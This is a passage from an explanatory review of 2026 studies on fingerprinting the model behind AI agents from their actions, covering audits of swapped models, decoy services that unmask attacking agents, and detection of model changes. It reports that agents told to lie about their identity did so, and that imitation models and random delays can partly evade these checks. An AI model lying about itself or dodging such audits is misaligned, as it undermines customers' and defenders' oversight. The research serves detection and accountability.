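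AgentProv is weaker when a provider swaps the model on only some requests. If the substitute handles half of them, every difference in shares halves, so the squared distance falls to a quarter. The test detected GPT-4o mini replacing GPT-4o when the substitute answered at least 60% of requests, but not at 50%. It detected GPT-5.4 mini replacing GPT-5.4 only when the substitute answered at least 70%.

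A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one. In a test with two sizes of Qwen2.5, the imitation passed the audit on requests it had trained on but failed on new ones, so an auditor should keep some requests secret.

### How does it work through a task?

Customers who use an agent to write code can see the sequence of decisions it makes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, designed three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the first test run either works or fails with a temporary error. After the error, some agents try again, while others look for the cause or change the code. The other two tasks show whether an agent checks its own work and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions.

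Their system, LIDAR, turns six such runs into 272 measurements and compares them with reference runs. Some of the measurements cover what the agent writes about its work rather than what it does. LIDAR identified the model from among 24 candidates with 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3% accuracy in three harnesses. Guessing would score about 4%. The candidates included some of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. LLMmap, which relies on a model's answers to chat questions, scored 45% to 57% in the same harnesses.

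LIDAR performed worse when the true model might be missing from the references. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from known models, and wrongly matched 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models to a known one.

### What can a website or a target of an attack see?

A website can record how an agent behaves on its pages, even though it can't set the agent a task. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and look for products on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and the time between them. A classifier used these records to identify the model, with an average F1 score of 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97.

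Timing was the most useful clue. Adding random delays between actions disrupted the classifier, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, because it could rely more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used. The site also needs to record many events, since the average score was only 0.27 after ten and 0.72 after a hundred.

All 14 models used the same harness in this test. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, its score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about as low as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website may therefore need to identify the harness as well as the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies the harness separately by running three open-source browsing agents on the same GPT model.

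The commands an agent runs can also identify its model. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that used the commands agents ran on a decoy computer to identify the right model family in 98% of automated attacks. Trace was tested on only seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario.

Their own system, Shibboleth, gives the defender more evidence. It consists of decoy services that offer something an attacking agent wants, such as login details. To get it, the agent has to state which model it runs on and write short documents, such as a record of a planned change. On two of these services, Shibboleth correctly identified which of 15 models was behind the attack 90% to 92% of the time.

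Most of this accuracy came from agents naming themselves. Using only the documents, Shibboleth was right 36% to 54% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a test where an attacker told six models to lie, self-naming was right only 8% of the time, but the writing still identified the model 77% of the time. Few of the strongest commercial models were tested, because they tend to refuse to carry out attacks.

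Another decoy identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. It used technical differences, such as how long each harness waits for a slow command and whether it hides passwords from the model. A defender could identify the harness first, then try to name the model using reference recordings from that harness.

### Has the model changed, or only its settings?

A customer can check for a new model behind an unchanged name by recording the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks and repeating the tasks later. Wang, Xie and colleagues recommend doing this periodically and treating a lasting difference as evidence of a new model. However, they compared known models in their experiments and did not test a live service before and after an update.

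Changing the settings or harness can also change how a model behaves. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured these effects in 143,209 programming runs by agents built on 117 models. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31 actions per task at its lowest reasoning effort and 54 at the highest tested. Claude Opus 4.7 used built-in editing tools for 37% of its edits in one harness and 92% in another.

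Other habits were more stable. For example, reading files made up 23% to 25% of Opus 4.8's actions at every effort level. A customer should therefore keep the harness, tasks and settings fixed, and compare several habits instead of one total. Recording the original model at more than one effort level also helps. If one of those recordings matches the new behaviour, the service may have changed only the effort level.

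A hidden system prompt leaves a separate trace because it raises the input token count that the provider reports. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the reported counts with their own for nine services and found unexplained extra tokens in five. Model Equality Testing flagged all five as different from the advertised model, but AgentProv flagged only the one with the most extra tokens. The other four probably ran the advertised model with an added prompt, though nobody outside the companies could confirm this. Extra tokens with unchanged tool choices point to a new prompt, while a new model is more likely when the tool choices change but the token count doesn't.

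### Do stronger agents act more alike?

If a task has one efficient solution, strong agents may all find it, while weaker agents remain recognisable by their detours and mistakes. But many tasks have several equally good solutions, and an agent's skill doesn't determine which one it picks. Suppose one agent picks the first of two equivalent tools 80% of the time, and another picks it 20% of the time. An observer who sees one choice can name the right agent 80% of the time. With ten independent choices, that rises to 98%.

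More efficient agents could still be harder to identify because they leave less to observe. If the observer saw three choices instead of ten, it would be right about 90% of the time. This may matter in practice, since GPT-5.6 Sol took about half as many actions per programming task as GPT-5.4.

The ideal experiment would run several generations of each developer's models on the same tasks in the same harness, then retrain a classifier for each generation. None of these studies did that, but three offer indirect evidence.

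Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how accurately their 14 browsing agents answered questions with how easy the agents were to identify. The correlation was 0.14, which could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly (88%) and had an F1 score for identification of 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model built for operating computers, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 score of 0.90, while Qwen3.5 27B answered 63% correctly and had an F1 score of 0.97. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the result rules out only a strong correlation.

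Agents can be about equally successful and still work differently. Badertdinov and Golubev examined 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved almost the same share of programming tasks. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions and the share of them spent exploring the code. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed this much only 6.4% of the time.

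Their data also show which habits converged as two developers released newer models. The first three rows of the table give, in order, the share of an agent's test runs, file reads and edits that used that row's technique.

| Habit | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tests with shortened output | 22.7% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Reads only selected lines of a file | 6.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 76.4% |
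| Edits files with short Python scripts | 0.3% | 55.1% | 7.7% | 72.1% |
| Actions per task | 47.2 | 24.4 | 47.6 | 12.8 |

Claude and GPT models now both run tests with shortened output almost every time, so this habit no longer distinguishes them. They also became more alike in how they read files, but grew further apart in how they edit files and how many actions they take. Part of the gap in actions comes from effort settings, which were high for the Claude models and medium for the GPT models. The settings can't explain why the gap widened, since each family's setting stayed the same.

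*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) identified which of ten programming agents had produced a single run 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Newer Claude models used a smaller set of procedures. Claude 3 Opus solved 12% of its tasks, and 44 procedures covered 90% of its behaviour. Claude 4 solved 59%, and 35 procedures covered the same share. Yet Claude 4 was one of the two easiest agents to identify, while Claude 3 Opus was one of the two hardest. An agent with fewer habits can be easier to identify if other agents don't share them. More than half of Claude 4's steps, for example, consisted of reading one file straight after another, five times the usual rate.

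Oderinwale also found that agents behaved most alike when their models were released around the same time or when one had been trained on the other's runs. Competing models from the same year may therefore be harder to tell apart than models from different years, even if models within each new generation are no harder to tell apart than those in the last.
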